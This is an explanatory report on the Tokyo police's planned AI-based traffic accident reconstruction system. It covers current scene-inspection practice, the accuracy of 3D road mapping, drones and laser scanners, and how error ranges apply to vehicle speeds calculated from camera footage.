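# AI reconstruction of traffic accidents: the Tokyo police plan

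## What the Tokyo police plan and how crashes are investigated now

Traffic accident reconstruction uses the evidence a crash leaves behind to work out where each vehicle and person was, how fast they were moving, and in what order things happened. Police, insurers and courts use reconstructions to decide who was at fault. Investigators have long worked from tyre marks, vehicle damage and what drivers and witnesses remember. More recently, they have also used camera footage, 3D scans of roads and the data that many cars store from the seconds around an impact.

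In November 2026 the Japanese news agency Jiji Press reported that Tokyo's Metropolitan Police Department plans to combine some of this material in a single system that uses AI. The department wants to spend less time measuring crash scenes while traffic waits. Little about the design is public, so for now, how far to trust the system's output depends mostly on the methods any such system has to use and how large their errors are.

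### The plan as reported

The main account in English is Tuoi Tre News' *Tokyo police to introduce AI-based accident reconstruction system* (2026), which reproduces Jiji's story of 4 November. The system would combine 3D spatial data from the accident site with footage from nearby security cameras. The 3D data would come from a mobile mapping system, a vehicle with cameras, positioning equipment and often a laser scanner that records its surroundings in 3D as it drives. Jiji describes the mapping system as existing, which could mean that the police already run such vehicles or only that the technology is on the market. Jiji mentions cameras on the vehicles but no laser scanner, and whether they have one affects how finely they can measure a road.

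Investigators would then extract speeds, distances and relative positions on a screen. They could also simulate the collision from above and from the viewpoints of drivers and pedestrians. The department expects all this to make reports and diagrams easier to prepare.

These outputs differ in how directly they rest on evidence. The distance from a kerb to a traffic light is measured content, because a sensor recorded both and the investigator reads off the gap. A car's speed is inferred content, because someone calculates it, by a stated method, from the car's position in successive images. A view through a pedestrian's eyes mixes the two, and if no camera recorded the far side of a parked van, the software must either leave that part blank or fill it with something plausible. Anything a model supplies because it is plausible is generated content, which can look as reliable on a screen as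 measured or inferred content.

Jiji's story is vaguest about what the AI would do. An article on the German news site Sumikai, *Künstliche Intelligenz soll in Japan Unfallhergänge aufklären* (Ziegler, 2026), is a little more specific. According to it, the AI would match the 3D models against footage from surrounding security cameras and dashcams. That would be a fairly modest task, closer to aligning existing records than to generating a new one. But Jiji's English text does not mention dashcams, and a secondhand summary is weak evidence of how the system is designed.

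The police plan to start tests in June 2027 and begin full operation in January 2028. They have included the costs in their budget request for the fiscal year from April 2027 to March 2028. Because the tests and the launch fall in the same fiscal year, they are asking for the money before they have any test results. Jiji does not report the amount. The previous year's request, summarized in the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和８年度予算要求概要* (2025), totaled 726 billion yen, including 10.6 billion for accident investigation and traffic enforcement combined, up from 9.3 billion. The summary does not mention a reconstruction system.

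### The on-site inspection

For fatal accidents and hit-and-runs, the police now rely on an on-site inspection (*jikkyō kenbun*), in which officers examine and measure the scene without a warrant, often with the people involved present. They record it in an inspection report with diagrams and photographs. Keizō Shibusawa, who taught traffic forensics in the police and is now an accident analyst, explains the procedure in detail in *交通事故実況見分調書作成実務必携* (澁澤, 2023), a handbook for officers who write these reports. The National Police Agency standardised the forms and symbols in a circular worked out with the Supreme Public Prosecutors Office, but hit-and-runs and the most serious accidents need a fuller record than the circular sets out.

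Officers first protect the scene and themselves with cones, arrow boards and tape, and restrict or stop traffic. Then they record evidence that will not last, such as tyre marks, gouges in the asphalt, debris and where the vehicles came to rest. They rarely have time to examine all of it, which is why serious crashes lead to long road closures. Shibusawa advises officers at the roadside to examine only a car's position relative to the marks and anything that towing would change. The damage is examined closely later, at the place where the car is towed.

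Investigators then rely on those involved to point out where things happened on the road. Shibusawa divides a crash into six moments: the driver notices a danger, judges it, tries to avoid it, and collides, then the vehicle changes course and stops. A useful inspection locates as many of these as possible on the road. According to Jiji, officers position vehicles as they were at the time of the crash and take measurements from there. They mark the positions in chalk or tape. Shibusawa recommends marking no more than necessary, for instance the distance from the road's edge to the side of the car and the position of one front corner.

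As well as the crash itself, officers measure the width of each lane, the cut-off corners of a junction, the angle at which streets meet and the line of a curve. Shibusawa's standard is that an officer back at the station must be able to redraw the scene from the notes alone. If the notes do not record exactly where a skid mark began and ended, the defence can argue in court that the diagram does not show where the mark was.

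Besides taking measurements, officers photograph the scene from the driver's direction of approach, from the opposite direction and, where there is a footbridge or a tall building, from above. If something blocked the view, they photograph the spot where it was blocked and the spot where it opened up. If the case depends on whether a driver could have seen the victim, they run a separate visibility test, with the suspect present, to find which parts of the road the vehicle hides from the driver's seat. The simulated driver's view in the Tokyo plan would be a digital counterpart to that test.

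All of this goes into the scene diagram, which is part of the inspection report. Shibusawa cites a saying among officers that the report is about eighty per cent finished once the diagram exists, and adds that they cannot start questioning a suspect without one. The diagram also has to show the scene to judges who never went there. Faster diagrams would therefore let officers question suspects sooner, as well as finish the report faster. Some of this time can be saved without AI. Miyagi's prefectural police, for example, already keep blank computer drawings of accident-prone junctions.

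An obvious weakness of the procedure is that several of its key points come from the memories of people with a stake in the outcome. Shibusawa includes a note on what to do when explanations at the scene contradict each other, but when a collision kills a pedestrian, there may be nobody to contradict the driver. Camera footage helps most in these cases, because the police can use it to check a position they would otherwise have to take on someone's word.

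### What a stored model of the road could replace

The photograph with Jiji's story shows an inspection under traffic restrictions in Adachi Ward, in northern Tokyo, on 22 December 2025, after a fatal hit-and-run. This was almost certainly the hit-and-run of 24 November, when the driver of a stolen car hit a woman crossing a street, ran into four people on a pavement and caused a pileup. Two people died. Within a day investigators had an eyewitness account and video of the car hitting the woman, according to Jiji Press' *2nd Victim Dies in Tokyo Car Stampede* (2025). Jiji Press' *Man Rearrested over Fatal Hit-and-Run in Tokyo's Adachi Ward* (2025) reports that police rearrested a 37-year-old man on 15 December on suspicion of dangerous driving resulting in death.

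If the identification is right, officers were restricting traffic on a public road four weeks after the crash. By then rain and passing cars would have removed most of the perishable evidence, so they could mostly establish only where the vehicles stood, how far apart they were, and what a person could see from where. A good 3D model of the road could plausibly let them do much of that work at a desk. Someone would still have to visit soon after the crash to record the skid marks, debris and wrecked car, because a map made before the crash doesn't show them. Jiji's wording fits this reading, since the system is meant to reduce the need for lengthy inspections.

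### The burden, in hours and in cases

Jiji reports that inspections sometimes require traffic restrictions of two to three hours, and that some involve more than 20 staff, including those directing traffic. Twenty people working for two to three hours would take 40 to 60 person-hours, excluding travel and the drawing and writing afterwards. This estimate is for a large inspection, not an average one, and Jiji does not say whether the longest inspections also have the most staff.

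The number of deaths is easier to establish than the number of hit-and-runs. The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's annual summary, *都内の交通事故発生状況（２０２５年中）* (2026), gives the totals for 2024 and 2025, and its monthly count, *東京都内の交通人身事故発生状況(令和8年10月末)* (2026), gives those for 2026. A leaflet from Itabashi City (2026), one of Tokyo's wards, splits the Tokyo-wide totals by severity.

| Tokyo | 2024 | 2025 | January–October 2026 |
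|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with injury or death | 30,103 | 30,176 | 23,817 |
| Of these, fatal | 145 | 133 | no figure |
| Of these, with serious injury | 1,878 | 2,074 | no figure |
| Deaths | 146 | 134 | 104 |

The annual summary doesn't count hit-and-runs separately, so the caseload has a known minimum but no firm maximum. Fatal accidents alone come to between two and three a week. If the police also used the system for every accident with serious injury, they would have about six cases a day, but nobody has reported that they plan to. Fatal cases are unlikely to increase much. Deaths in the first ten months of 2026 were ten below the same period of 2025, and the city's road safety plan for 2026 to 2030 sets a target of 110 or fewer deaths a year (Tokyo Metropolitan Government, *第12次東京都交通安全計画の概要について*, 2026).

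If every fatal accident in 2025 had needed a large inspection, the inspections would have taken 5,300 to 8,000 person-hours, roughly what three or four people work in a year. That is not much for a force that requested 502 billion yen for pay and allowances in fiscal 2026. Including hit-and-runs would raise the total and smaller inspections would lower it, but saving staff time at the roadside would not be a strong reason for the project on its own unless the caseload were very different.

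Reducing traffic delays may be a better argument for the plan than saving police time. Suppose, using hypothetical round numbers, that a road carries 1,000 vehicles an hour and that restrictions lasting two and a half hours delay each vehicle by five minutes. The total delay would be about 208 vehicle-hours, several times the police time. Jiji mentions congestion and economic losses but gives no estimate of either.

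Of the 134 people who died in Tokyo traffic accidents in 2025, 60 were pedestrians, 35 were on motorcycles or mopeds, 21 were on bicycles and 18 were in cars or other four-wheeled vehicles, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department. Pedestrians carry no device that logs speed and braking, and 58 of the 134 died at night, when security cameras record least well. A system that reconstructs these accidents would often have to track a small, poorly lit figure, which is harder than tracking a car in daylight.

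### The response, and what is still unknown

The American magazine *Popular Science* covered the story a day after Jiji, drawing on a *Japan Times* report. In *Tokyo police consider using AI to reconstruct traffic accidents*, DeGeurin (2026) acknowledges that digital reconstruction could in theory reduce inspections that close roads for hours. But he says there are few details about how the system will work, and warns that AI reconstructions carry risks, especially if they rely on generative AI, which produces new text, images or video from patterns learned in training and can fabricate data.

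The headline says the police "consider" using AI, while Jiji reports that they plan to introduce it. "Plan" is more accurate, given the dates for tests and launch and the budget request, and DeGeurin's own text describes a system in development. Still, the budget may not be approved, and the tests may fail.

The warning about fabrication depends on a condition that nobody outside the project can check. DeGeurin's examples are court filings and police reports written with AI, and AI-enhanced video and audio in trials, but none is a crash reconstruction. As far as he can tell, Tokyo's would be the first systematic use of AI reconstruction for traffic accidents, so there is no track record to judge it by. The nearest precedent he offers is from Pune in India, where police in 2024 reportedly considered a digital reconstruction of a drunk-driving crash that killed two pedestrians. It is unclear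 whether they made one.

"AI reconstruction" can also mean quite different things. 24 Канал's *Поліція Токіо хоче використовувати ШІ для відтворення ДТП у 3D* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on the same reporting, describes two research projects. In Munich, a technical university and the Bavarian criminal police built a system that assembles thousands of crime-scene photographs into a 3D model and labels the objects in it. Researchers at Hasselt University in Belgium are in the early stages of developing a tool for police and insurers based on multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text. Both kinds of system can mislabel objects, such as mistaking a bicycle for a motorcycle, but a language model can also write a fluent account of a turn that no camera recorded.

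Neither Jiji nor DeGeurin reports which kind Tokyo is buying or building, who the supplier is, or whether any part of the system is generative. There are no published error rates. This gap is serious because a speed estimate is hard to use without an error range, meaning the span of values the evidence allows and how confident one can be in it. If the estimate is 58 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit, the driver was speeding if the evidence rules out anything below 55, but may not have been if it also allows 48.

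Other, more practical unknowns are how old the 3D data may be when a crash happens, whether dashcam footage counts as an input, which accidents qualify, and whether officers will still measure by hand as a check. It is also unclear whether the screen will show which content is measured, inferred or generated, and whether a defendant's own expert will be able to rerun the calculation.

Whatever the system turns out to contain, a reconstruction from map data and footage has to pass through these steps:

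1. Measure the road, usually as a point cloud: a 3D record made of many measured points, each with coordinates.
2. Calibrate each camera, which means working out its position, direction and lens distortion so that places in the image match places on the road.
3. Follow the vehicles and people from image to image and calculate their speeds. The frame rate, the number of images per second, limits how finely this can divide time.
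4. Calculate the collision from marks, damage and, where a vehicle has one, the event data recorder, a device that stores speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash.
5. Join the results into one sequence, with an error range for each value and a label on anything that a model generated.
6. Draw the views from above and from the people involved.
7. Test the whole method on crashes where the true speeds and positions are known.
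8. Present the result in court, in a form that the other side can check.

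## Measuring the road in three dimensions

Every distance an investigator reads off a 3D model includes the model's own error, so how and when someone measured the road matters. The model is normally a point cloud, which on a screen looks rather like a photograph the viewer can rotate. Its points count as measured content, but each one involves a fair amount of calculation.

### How a drive becomes a point cloud

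A laser scanner on a car measures only the distance and direction to each point it hits. To locate that point on the road, software also needs the car's position at that instant and which way it was facing. Much of the error comes from estimating these.

The first input is satellite positioning. A receiver on the roof calculates its position by timing signals from several satellites. Alone, it is accurate to within a few metres, but comparing its signals with those received at a nearby base station, whose position is known, can reduce the error to a centimetre or two under an open sky. Trees and buildings block some signals, and buildings also reflect them, which makes a satellite seem further away than it is. Narrow streets between tall buildings are therefore the hardest places to map.

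Motion sensors help fill gaps in satellite reception. An inertial measurement unit records the car's accelerations and rotations, often a hundred or more times a second, and a wheel sensor may measure the distance travelled. Software can use these measurements to estimate the car's position when the satellite signal is poor, but small errors add up over the length of the gap. A Kalman filter, a standard method of weighting measurements by their reliability, combines the satellite and motion data into one path. Because the map isn't needed during the drive, the software can also process the recording backwards and use good reception after a gap to correct the path inside it.

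It can then place each laser point:

*point on the road = car's position + car's rotation × (scanner's rotation × measured point + scanner's offset)*

The scanner's rotation and offset describe how it is mounted on the car. An error in any term moves the measured point, and the effect of a rotation error grows with distance. If the car's heading is wrong by a tenth of a degree, a kerb 10 metres away shifts by 1.7 cm in the scan and a wall 20 metres away by 3.5 cm. Timing also matters because the car moves while the scanner turns. For *Vehicle-Based Mobile Mapping Test Platform*, Tamimi, Süleymanoglu and colleagues (2026) drove a Tesla with a roof-mounted scanner around a university campus in Ohio at about 15 km/h. Even at that speed, it moved 42 cm during a single turn of the scanner, so they had to calculate the car's position separately for every point.

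With cameras alone, the software has to find the same detail, such as the corner of a painted arrow, in several overlapping images and calculate where the lines of sight cross. Police drones also use this method, called photogrammetry. It works best on surfaces with plenty of visible texture, and less well on plain asphalt or in the dark. Jiji mentions only cameras on Tokyo's vehicles, so the police may be planning to use photogrammetry.

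The last step is to align the recordings, because surveyors often drive a street more than once and two passes never coincide exactly. Software shifts and bends the recorded paths until shared features line up, or until the point cloud matches control points surveyors measured separately. When this goes wrong, a pole or kerb may appear twice, a few centimetres apart, which is one of the few errors a layperson can spot on the screen.

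### How large the errors are

Absolute error is the distance between a point in the cloud and its true place on Earth. Relative error is the error in the distance between two points in the same cloud. If the whole cloud sits 10 cm too far north, its absolute error is 10 cm, but the distance between two kerbs is still right. For a crash, relative error usually matters more, because investigators want to know how wide a lane was or how far a car stood from the stop line. Absolute error matters when they add data with its own coordinates, such as satellite positions from a dashcam.

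A 3D error of about 2 cm is realistic for a professional laser system with control points. In *Impact of Terrain and Environment on the Accuracy of Vehicle-Based Mobile Mapping*, Běloch (2025) drove such a system along 5.5 km of road in Pilsen, Czech Republic, with control points a kilometre apart, and compared the resulting point cloud with 109 ground points. When he processed the whole route together, the 3D error had a standard deviation of 1.7 cm on an open road, 2.0 cm in a residential area and 2.1 cm in a forest. Nearly all of the difference was in the heights. (Roughly two thirds of errors usually fall within one standard deviation of the average, and about 95 per cent within two.)

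The scanner may be slightly more accurate than these figures, because Běloch located most of the ground points by satellite, and his repeated measurements of them varied by about as much. In the residential area he also surveyed the points to about 2 mm with a total station, an instrument on a tripod that measures angles and distances. Measured against those points, the scanner's standard deviation was 1.6 cm with the best of three software alignment settings and 2.0 cm, a quarter higher, with the other two.

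Běloch's two passes differed from each other by about 1.5 cm. This comparison could miss some of the relative error because he tied both passes to the same control points, and a mistake in one of those points would affect both passes. After alignment, the estimated error in the car's path had four clear peaks, all where the car had to stop at a junction, which is a weakness that matters for crashes.

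Tamimi and colleagues used cheaper equipment and no control points along the route, and they measured absolute and relative error separately. They compared building corners, door frames and similar features with a scan from a tripod. The median absolute error was 6.4 cm over 25 features, and the median relative error was 2.5 cm over 15 distances. On a street with large trees and tall buildings, the absolute error rose to 13.2 cm and the relative error to 7.9 cm, though the relative figure does not quite match the paper's own breakdown by distance and can be based on no more than one or two pairs of features.

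Eight centimetres is 0.4 per cent of 20 metres, so it would make little difference to a speed calculated over that distance, but it could matter a lot when judging whether a wheel had crossed the centre line.

Individual points can have much larger errors than these medians. In the Ohio cloud, points on a wall spread over a band about 30 cm thick, compared with 5 cm in the tripod scan. A corner or door frame can be located to within a few centimetres only because many points define it. A kerb 15 cm high could be hard to make out in a cloud like that. The result also depends partly on where the investigator clicks. When the researchers picked the same features three times, their picks varied by 1.0 to 1.5 cm. The spacing of the points adds a little more uncertainty. LiDAR News' *Mobile Mapping Systems* describes a 2014 survey of the narrow streets in central Trento, Italy, that produced points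 2 to 3 cm apart on average. The true edge of a painted line could lie anywhere in such a gap.

All of these figures come from lasers. Tokyo's police will need their own error figures if their vehicles carry only cameras or if they buy cheap equipment. Tamimi and colleagues also fixed a handheld scanner to their car, and at driving speed its position drifted or it failed completely. Officers can check any system's map at a crash site by measuring a few distances between fixed objects and comparing them with the same distances in the point cloud.

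### A map from before the crash or a scan from after it

Jiji does not report whether Tokyo's police would map roads in advance or send a vehicle out after each crash. The police mainly want the system to shorten closures, which suggests mapping in advance, because a vehicle can do that in ordinary traffic. Běloch drove at average speeds of 20 and 35 km/h. A vehicle could also map the road after it reopened, which would record the current layout without a closure, but traffic would already have run over the marks.

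A map made in advance can go out of date. The city may have repainted a crossing or moved a stop line, a hedge may have grown enough to hide a child, or there may have been roadworks on the night of the crash. An old layout looks as convincing on screen as a current one, so investigators need to know when the map was made and compare the map with their own photographs of the scene.

The more basic limitation is that an advance map contains nothing of the crash itself. In GIM International's *Modern Laser Scanner Helps UK Police*, Dave Foster, a senior collision investigator in North Yorkshire, distinguishes the scene from the detail of the collision, such as gouges in the road. An advance map can supply most of the scene but none of that detail, so officers would still have to record tyre marks, debris and resting positions before the road reopens, as they do now. They would also have to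 note anything temporary that affected the crash, such as a parked van, roadworks signs or standing water.

They also need to know the damage to the vehicles and the angle of the collision. In their budget request for fiscal 2016, Gifu's prefectural police listed both, along with the traces on the road, as essential material for expert analysis.

In a 2019 handbook on dashcam footage, the National Police Agency warned that crashes leave fewer vehicle parts and road marks than they used to, because car manufacturing has changed and roads have improved. With fewer marks, officers have less to measure while traffic waits. But if they miss the only tyre mark at a scene, the advance map will not help them.

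Officers can combine the two kinds of record by photographing or scanning the small area with the marks and fitting the result into the advance map. To line them up, they can use things that appear in both, such as manhole covers and the corners of painted lines. If they use more shared points than the fit requires, the remaining mismatch shows how good the fit is. If a manhole cover is 20 cm out of place, either the fit is poor or the road has changed, and investigators should find out which before they measure anything else.

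### What other Japanese police forces do

Other Japanese police forces have measured crash scenes digitally for years, so Tokyo's plan is a smaller step than the headlines suggest. The older method uses a total station, an instrument that measures the angle and distance to a prism, which an officer holds on a pole at each point of interest. This is accurate but records only one point at a time. The method still appears to be in demand. A 2025 Hokkaido police procurement form is for eight "automatic traffic accident inspection systems", which come with prisms, tripods and tablets.

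Tripod laser scanners record everything in view. Gifu's police asked for one in 2016, noting that only seven prefectures still lacked similar equipment. They wanted better evidence for court, including trials with lay judges, and set no target for saving time. Kyoto's police issued rules for a laser measuring and drawing system on 20 October 2022. The public summary, *三次元レーザー計測図化システムの運用について* (2022), gives only the headings, which cover when and how to use the system, what to do after measuring, and how to dispatch the scanner. The heading on dispatch suggests that police stations share scanners. The summary does not state how large an error Kyoto's police accept.

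Osaka's police are the closest precedent for Tokyo. The Saga Shimbun's website reported on 19 October 2022 that they were working on a way to recreate a crash scene virtually in a 3D map. The lawyer Niwa (2023), in *3D地図による事故態様の再現*, discussed the method at a study group with a guest from the 3D mapping company Dynamic Map Platform. The advantages Niwa lists apply well beyond traffic accidents. A 3D record preserves a place that later changes, and investigators can repeat or extend an inspection without going back, which is also safer. In March 2023, an accident during an on-site inspection in Ina, Nagano Prefecture, seriously injured a participant.

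Niwa is more cautious about accuracy. He wants the police to document how they made the map, and wants close scrutiny of how they line footage up with it. His slides contain no error figures or closure times for Osaka, so the precedent shows that a Japanese force has tried the idea, but not how well it works.

Saitama Prefecture, Tokyo's northern neighbour, is giving its police 12.879 million yen to introduce drones for crash scenes, according to its fiscal 2026 budget sheet. The police's summary of their main budget measures says this pays for two drones, a computer, software and training for the national licence that pilots need. The software removes distortion from the aerial photographs, joins them, produces a point cloud and helps an officer draw the scene diagram from it. At present, officers measure by hand or with digital stereo cameras.

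The police aim to spend 40 minutes less per case measuring under traffic control and 165 minutes less drawing. The sheet lists these targets as outcome indicators for a project due to start that year, and no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. If the targets are realistic, about four fifths of the time saved would be desk work, which would free up officers but not reduce delays for drivers.

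### Scanners, drones and mapping vehicles compared

Drones have recorded crash scenes faster than laser scanners in independent tests. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes a staged two-car collision that took 25 minutes to record by drone and an hour and 51 minutes by laser scanner, with no difference in accuracy. A scanner on a tripod cannot record what is behind a car, so officers have to move it and scan again, while a drone photographs most of the scene from above.

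The National Institute of Justice's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Can Support Law Enforcement in Crash Scene Reconstruction* (2018) lists several limits on drone use: bad weather, low light, aviation rules, obstacles near the road and the time it takes to get a drone to the scene. For Tokyo, low light may be the most serious of these, since more than four in ten of its traffic deaths happen at night. A laser scanner works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Rain makes scanning harder, because raindrops can produce false points and a wet road reflects much of the beam away from the scanner. None of these tests measured how much accuracy falls in the rain.

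Gifu expected to pay 26.46 million yen for one laser scanner, including a five-year lease and software. Saitama's 12.879 million yen for two drones covers only the first year, and about 3.5 million of that is for software and its maintenance. If those fees recur each year, the drones will cost about 27 million yen over five years, about as much as the scanner, excluding any further insurance or training. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Government awards police forces £2.7 million to tackle motorway closures* announced grants for 37 scanners, or about £73,000 each, and the police forces added their own money.

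| Method | Accuracy | Time on the road | Cost | Rain and darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total station | About 2 mm in Běloch's careful survey | One to two hours more than a drone (National Institute of Justice) | No figure | Works in the dark; slow in any weather |
| Tripod laser scanner | Picks of the same feature vary by 0.5 cm (Tamimi and colleagues) | 1 h 51 min at a staged crash (FHWA) | 26.46 million yen for one over five years (Gifu) | Works in the dark; rain causes false points |
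| Drone | Same as the scanner at the staged crash (FHWA) | 25 min at the same crash | 12.879 million yen for two in the first year (Saitama) | Bad weather and low light can rule it out |
| Mapping vehicle | About 2 cm (Běloch); 2.5 cm relative error with cheaper equipment (Tamimi and colleagues) | No closure if it maps in advance | No figure | Can choose a dry day if it maps in advance |

A mapping vehicle makes most sense for busy junctions, where one drive could provide measurements for several later cases. For a quiet street with one fatal crash in twenty years, a scan on the day of the crash would probably be cheaper and certainly more up to date.

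### How much closure time police have saved

The best-known figure from real crashes comes from Britain, where the trade magazine Motor Transport reported that laser scanners had saved an average of 44 minutes per investigation. A 2009 trial had suggested 39 minutes. The roads minister, Stephen Hammond, announced the result on 26 December 2012 in a statement that the Australian road safety body NRSPP (2012) republished. The average covers only 24 major incidents between July and October, from 27 police forces that had recently received scanners. The forces supplied the figures themselves, and the government had helped pay for the equipment. The result is reasonable evidence that scanners save time, but the evidence for the size of the saving is weak.

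Police Professional's *Scanner reduces road closure times* gives a larger figure for London, where the Metropolitan Police's scanner shortened closures after the most serious collisions by an average of an hour and a half. Those collisions presumably take the longest to measure.

American claims for drones are even larger. According to FHWA, the Washington State Patrol recorded more than 125 drone deployments and found that they shortened road closures by 80 per cent compared with other measuring methods. FHWA also reproduces a slide of results from 91 investigations by the patrol's Criminal Investigation Division between January and September 2018. An 80 per cent cut would reduce a three-hour closure to 36 minutes, leaving very little time for officers' other work. The patrol's figure may well hold for its own cases, but applying it to Tokyo would be optimistic.

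In Purdue University's *Drones shown to make traffic crash site assessments safer*, the engineer Darcy Bullock says a drone procedure maps a scene in five to eight minutes, compared with two to three hours for conventional mapping. Those times cover only the mapping. A sheriff's office in Indiana that worked with Purdue reported a smaller reduction, 60 per cent, in its total time at the scene. *Assessment of Indiana Unmanned Aerial System Crash Scene Mapping Program* (Desai, Mathew and colleagues, 2022) also concludes that drones help to clear roads sooner. Bullock co-wrote that paper, so these results do not come from separate groups.

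The National Institute of Justice's study is the most useful here because it separates the time spent measuring from the time taken to clear the road. At a mock crash scene, a drone collected the data one to two hours faster than a total station, but the road cleared only 35 to 45 minutes sooner, presumably because of other work at the scene. Officers spent about 28 minutes less at risk in the roadway. The full report, *Operational Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems for Crash Scene Reconstruction* (2017), also drew on interviews with three American police forces and found shorter closures with drones.

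Saitama's target of saving 40 minutes is plausible because it is close to both the British average and the American mock-crash result. A similar saving in Tokyo would shorten a closure of two to three hours by between a fifth and a third. But these studies all compared ways of measuring after a crash, and none tested a map made in advance. Such a map could save more time because officers would not have to measure the permanent layout. It could also save less, if Tokyo's police already use laser scanners and still have to close the road to record the marks.

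## Working out speed and position from camera footage

A camera records where things were at a series of instants. To work out their speed, someone has to convert their positions in the image into positions on the road, and the number of frames elapsed into seconds. With ordinary street cameras, the errors in these two steps are usually much larger than the few centimetres of error a good road map adds.

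### Securing the footage

Japan's National Police Agency issued its first guide to dashcam footage in December 2008, revised it in March 2019, and may have revised it again since. A lawyer has posted the 2019 version online with parts blacked out. Image analysts from the Tokyo police's traffic investigation division helped write that version, so it probably reflects how the force works. Most of the advice also applies to security cameras.

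Investigators first need to get the footage before the recorder erases it. Dashcams overwrite old video once their memory is full, according to a leaflet from Akita's prefectural police. The National Police Agency says a recorder in a private car holds about two to four hours of continuous video, and one in a commercial vehicle about 48 hours at lower quality. A witness who drives home and then commutes for a day or two may therefore erase footage of the crash without knowing it. Many recorders also save a separate clip when they detect a jolt, but merely driving past a crash would not trigger this.

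When officers arrest a driver, they can seize the car, its registration certificate and its key, but they need consent or a warrant to take the memory card holding the dashcam data. They should then copy the data promptly, in case they damage or delete the original. When the footage is on a home or company computer, the agency tells officers to consider that someone may have altered it. If they suspect this, they should leave the file as it is and consult specialists at headquarters.

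A dashcam's clock is often wrong unless it sets itself by satellite. To measure the error, officers film a radio-controlled clock with the dashcam and compare the two times on playback. They must also name the dashcam and the playback software in the case papers. The software matters because some dashcams calculate the speed they display from satellite positions, and the software may adjust that speed when reception is poor. The displayed speed also tends to lag behind the true speed.

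### Distance divided by time

The basic calculation is simple:

*speed in km/h = distance in metres ÷ time in seconds × 3.6*

To find the distance, investigators need two images in which they can tell exactly where the vehicle was. If the dashcam was in that vehicle, they choose a part of the car that stays still in the picture, such as the base of a wing mirror. They find one image in which that part lines up with the end of a painted line, and a later one in which it lines up with another landmark at the same height. For any other vehicle, they use the point where a tyre touches the road next to a marking. Then they measure the distance between the two landmarks at the scene.

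If there are no suitable landmarks, investigators take the recording car back to the scene and move it until its live picture matches the saved image. To find the speed of another vehicle, they also place a stand-in vehicle where that one appeared. They repeat this for the second image and measure how far the vehicle moved. With a 3D map, they could do the same matching on a screen, without putting two cars on the road. This may be the footage task on which the Tokyo system would save the most work.

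In the agency's worked example, a vehicle covers 10 metres in 0.34 seconds, which gives 105.8 km/h. A second example is a real case in which a driver fleeing a patrol car ran a red light and killed a pedestrian on a crossing. Investigators used dashcam footage from a taxi travelling to the right of the fleeing car, which had covered 33.2 metres in 1.4 seconds, or 85.3 km/h. A court convicted the driver of dangerous driving causing death. In a third case, a patrol car's camera filmed a fleeing motorcycle that took 20.2 seconds to cover 390 metres, an average of 69.5 km/h.

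The public copy of the handbook gives no error range for any of these speeds. The frame rates aren't public either, so the calculations here use an assumed rate of 30 images per second, or one every 0.033 seconds. A car rarely reaches a landmark at the instant the camera takes an image, so the investigator has to pick the nearest image. Each pick can be off by up to half an interval, so the measured time between two landmarks can be off by up to a whole interval. The last column below also allows for a map error of 10 cm at each end, in whichever direction makes the total error larger.

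| Measurement | Calculated speed (km/h) | Range with a timing error of one image (km/h) | Range with 10 cm of map error at each end as well (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m in 0.34 s | 105.8 | 96.4–117.4 | 94.5–119.7 |
| 33.2 m in 1.4 s | 85.3 | 83.4–87.5 | 82.9–88.0 |
| 390 m in 20.2 s | 69.5 | 69.4–69.6 | 69.4–69.7 |

The first measurement would not prove that the driver was speeding on a road with a 100 km/h limit. The second would prove it by a wide margin where the limit was 60 or even 80 km/h.

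For small errors, the percentage error in the speed is roughly the percentage error in the distance plus the percentage error in the time. Iuliani, Sawyer and colleagues use this rule in *ForeSpeed* (2025) to give each speed a range. In the first example, the distance contributes 2 per cent and the time almost 10 per cent. The car in that example travels 98 cm between one image and the next, so a more accurate map would hardly help if investigators still used it only to measure between landmarks.

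But a map can reduce the timing error in another way. Once investigators match the camera to the map, they can work out where the car was in each image, so they no longer have to guess when it passed a landmark. The remaining timing error is the uncertainty about when the camera took each image. Iuliani and colleagues allow 5 milliseconds for this at each end by default. With that allowance and the same 10 cm of position error at each end, the first result would be accurate to within about 5 km/h instead of about 12.

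### Why a longer stretch helps, and what it hides

Measuring over a longer stretch reduces the error range because the errors at the two ends stay about the same size while the distance and time grow. In 2023, the Netherlands Forensic Institute ran an exercise in which examiners had to find a car's average speed from video taken at 15 images per second. Iuliani and colleagues had only five usable images for one of their two measurements, in which the true speed was 81 km/h. They calculated 82.0 km/h, give or take 26.0, over the first interval between images, and 82.5 km/h, give or take 8.6, over all four intervals.

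However, this method gives only an average speed. Suppose a driver travels at 80 km/h for one second and then brakes hard for another, losing 7 metres per second. The car ends at about 55 km/h, and its average speed over the two seconds is 74 km/h. With a timing error of one frame, that average would be accurate to within about 1.2 km/h, but the car was travelling faster before the driver noticed the danger and might have hit someone at a lower speed. A narrow error range can therefore mislead readers who mistake the average for the impact speed.

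Investigators can calculate speeds over several short, overlapping stretches to find when braking began. These speeds have wider error ranges than a speed calculated over a longer stretch, and they depend more on the timing of individual images. According to *Determining Video Frame Capture Rate through Reverse Engineering* (2026), the average interval between images is good enough for calculating an average speed over several to a dozen images, but calculating speed from individual images requires reliable timing for each one.

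### When the images are not evenly spaced

The frame rate in a camera's specifications is often only an average. FCN's *Expert Response*, a model statement for British police experts, includes an example in which a security camera recorded 15 images per second. When the examiner tested the system with calibrated timers, the intervals between images repeated in the pattern 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04 seconds. A car travelled 51.8 metres, measured in a laser-scanned point cloud, during nine repeats of this pattern, or 1.8 seconds. This gave a speed of 64 mph, give or take 0.65 mph (about 103 km/h).

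If software had assumed evenly spaced frames and calculated the speed for each interval, the car would have seemed to jump between roughly 62 and 124 km/h, even though its speed was steady. An automated system could mistake this for braking. The examiner in the British example considered the timing error too small to count, which is reasonable only because of the test with the timers. An error of 0.04 seconds would have changed the result by about 1.4 mph, more than twice the stated margin.

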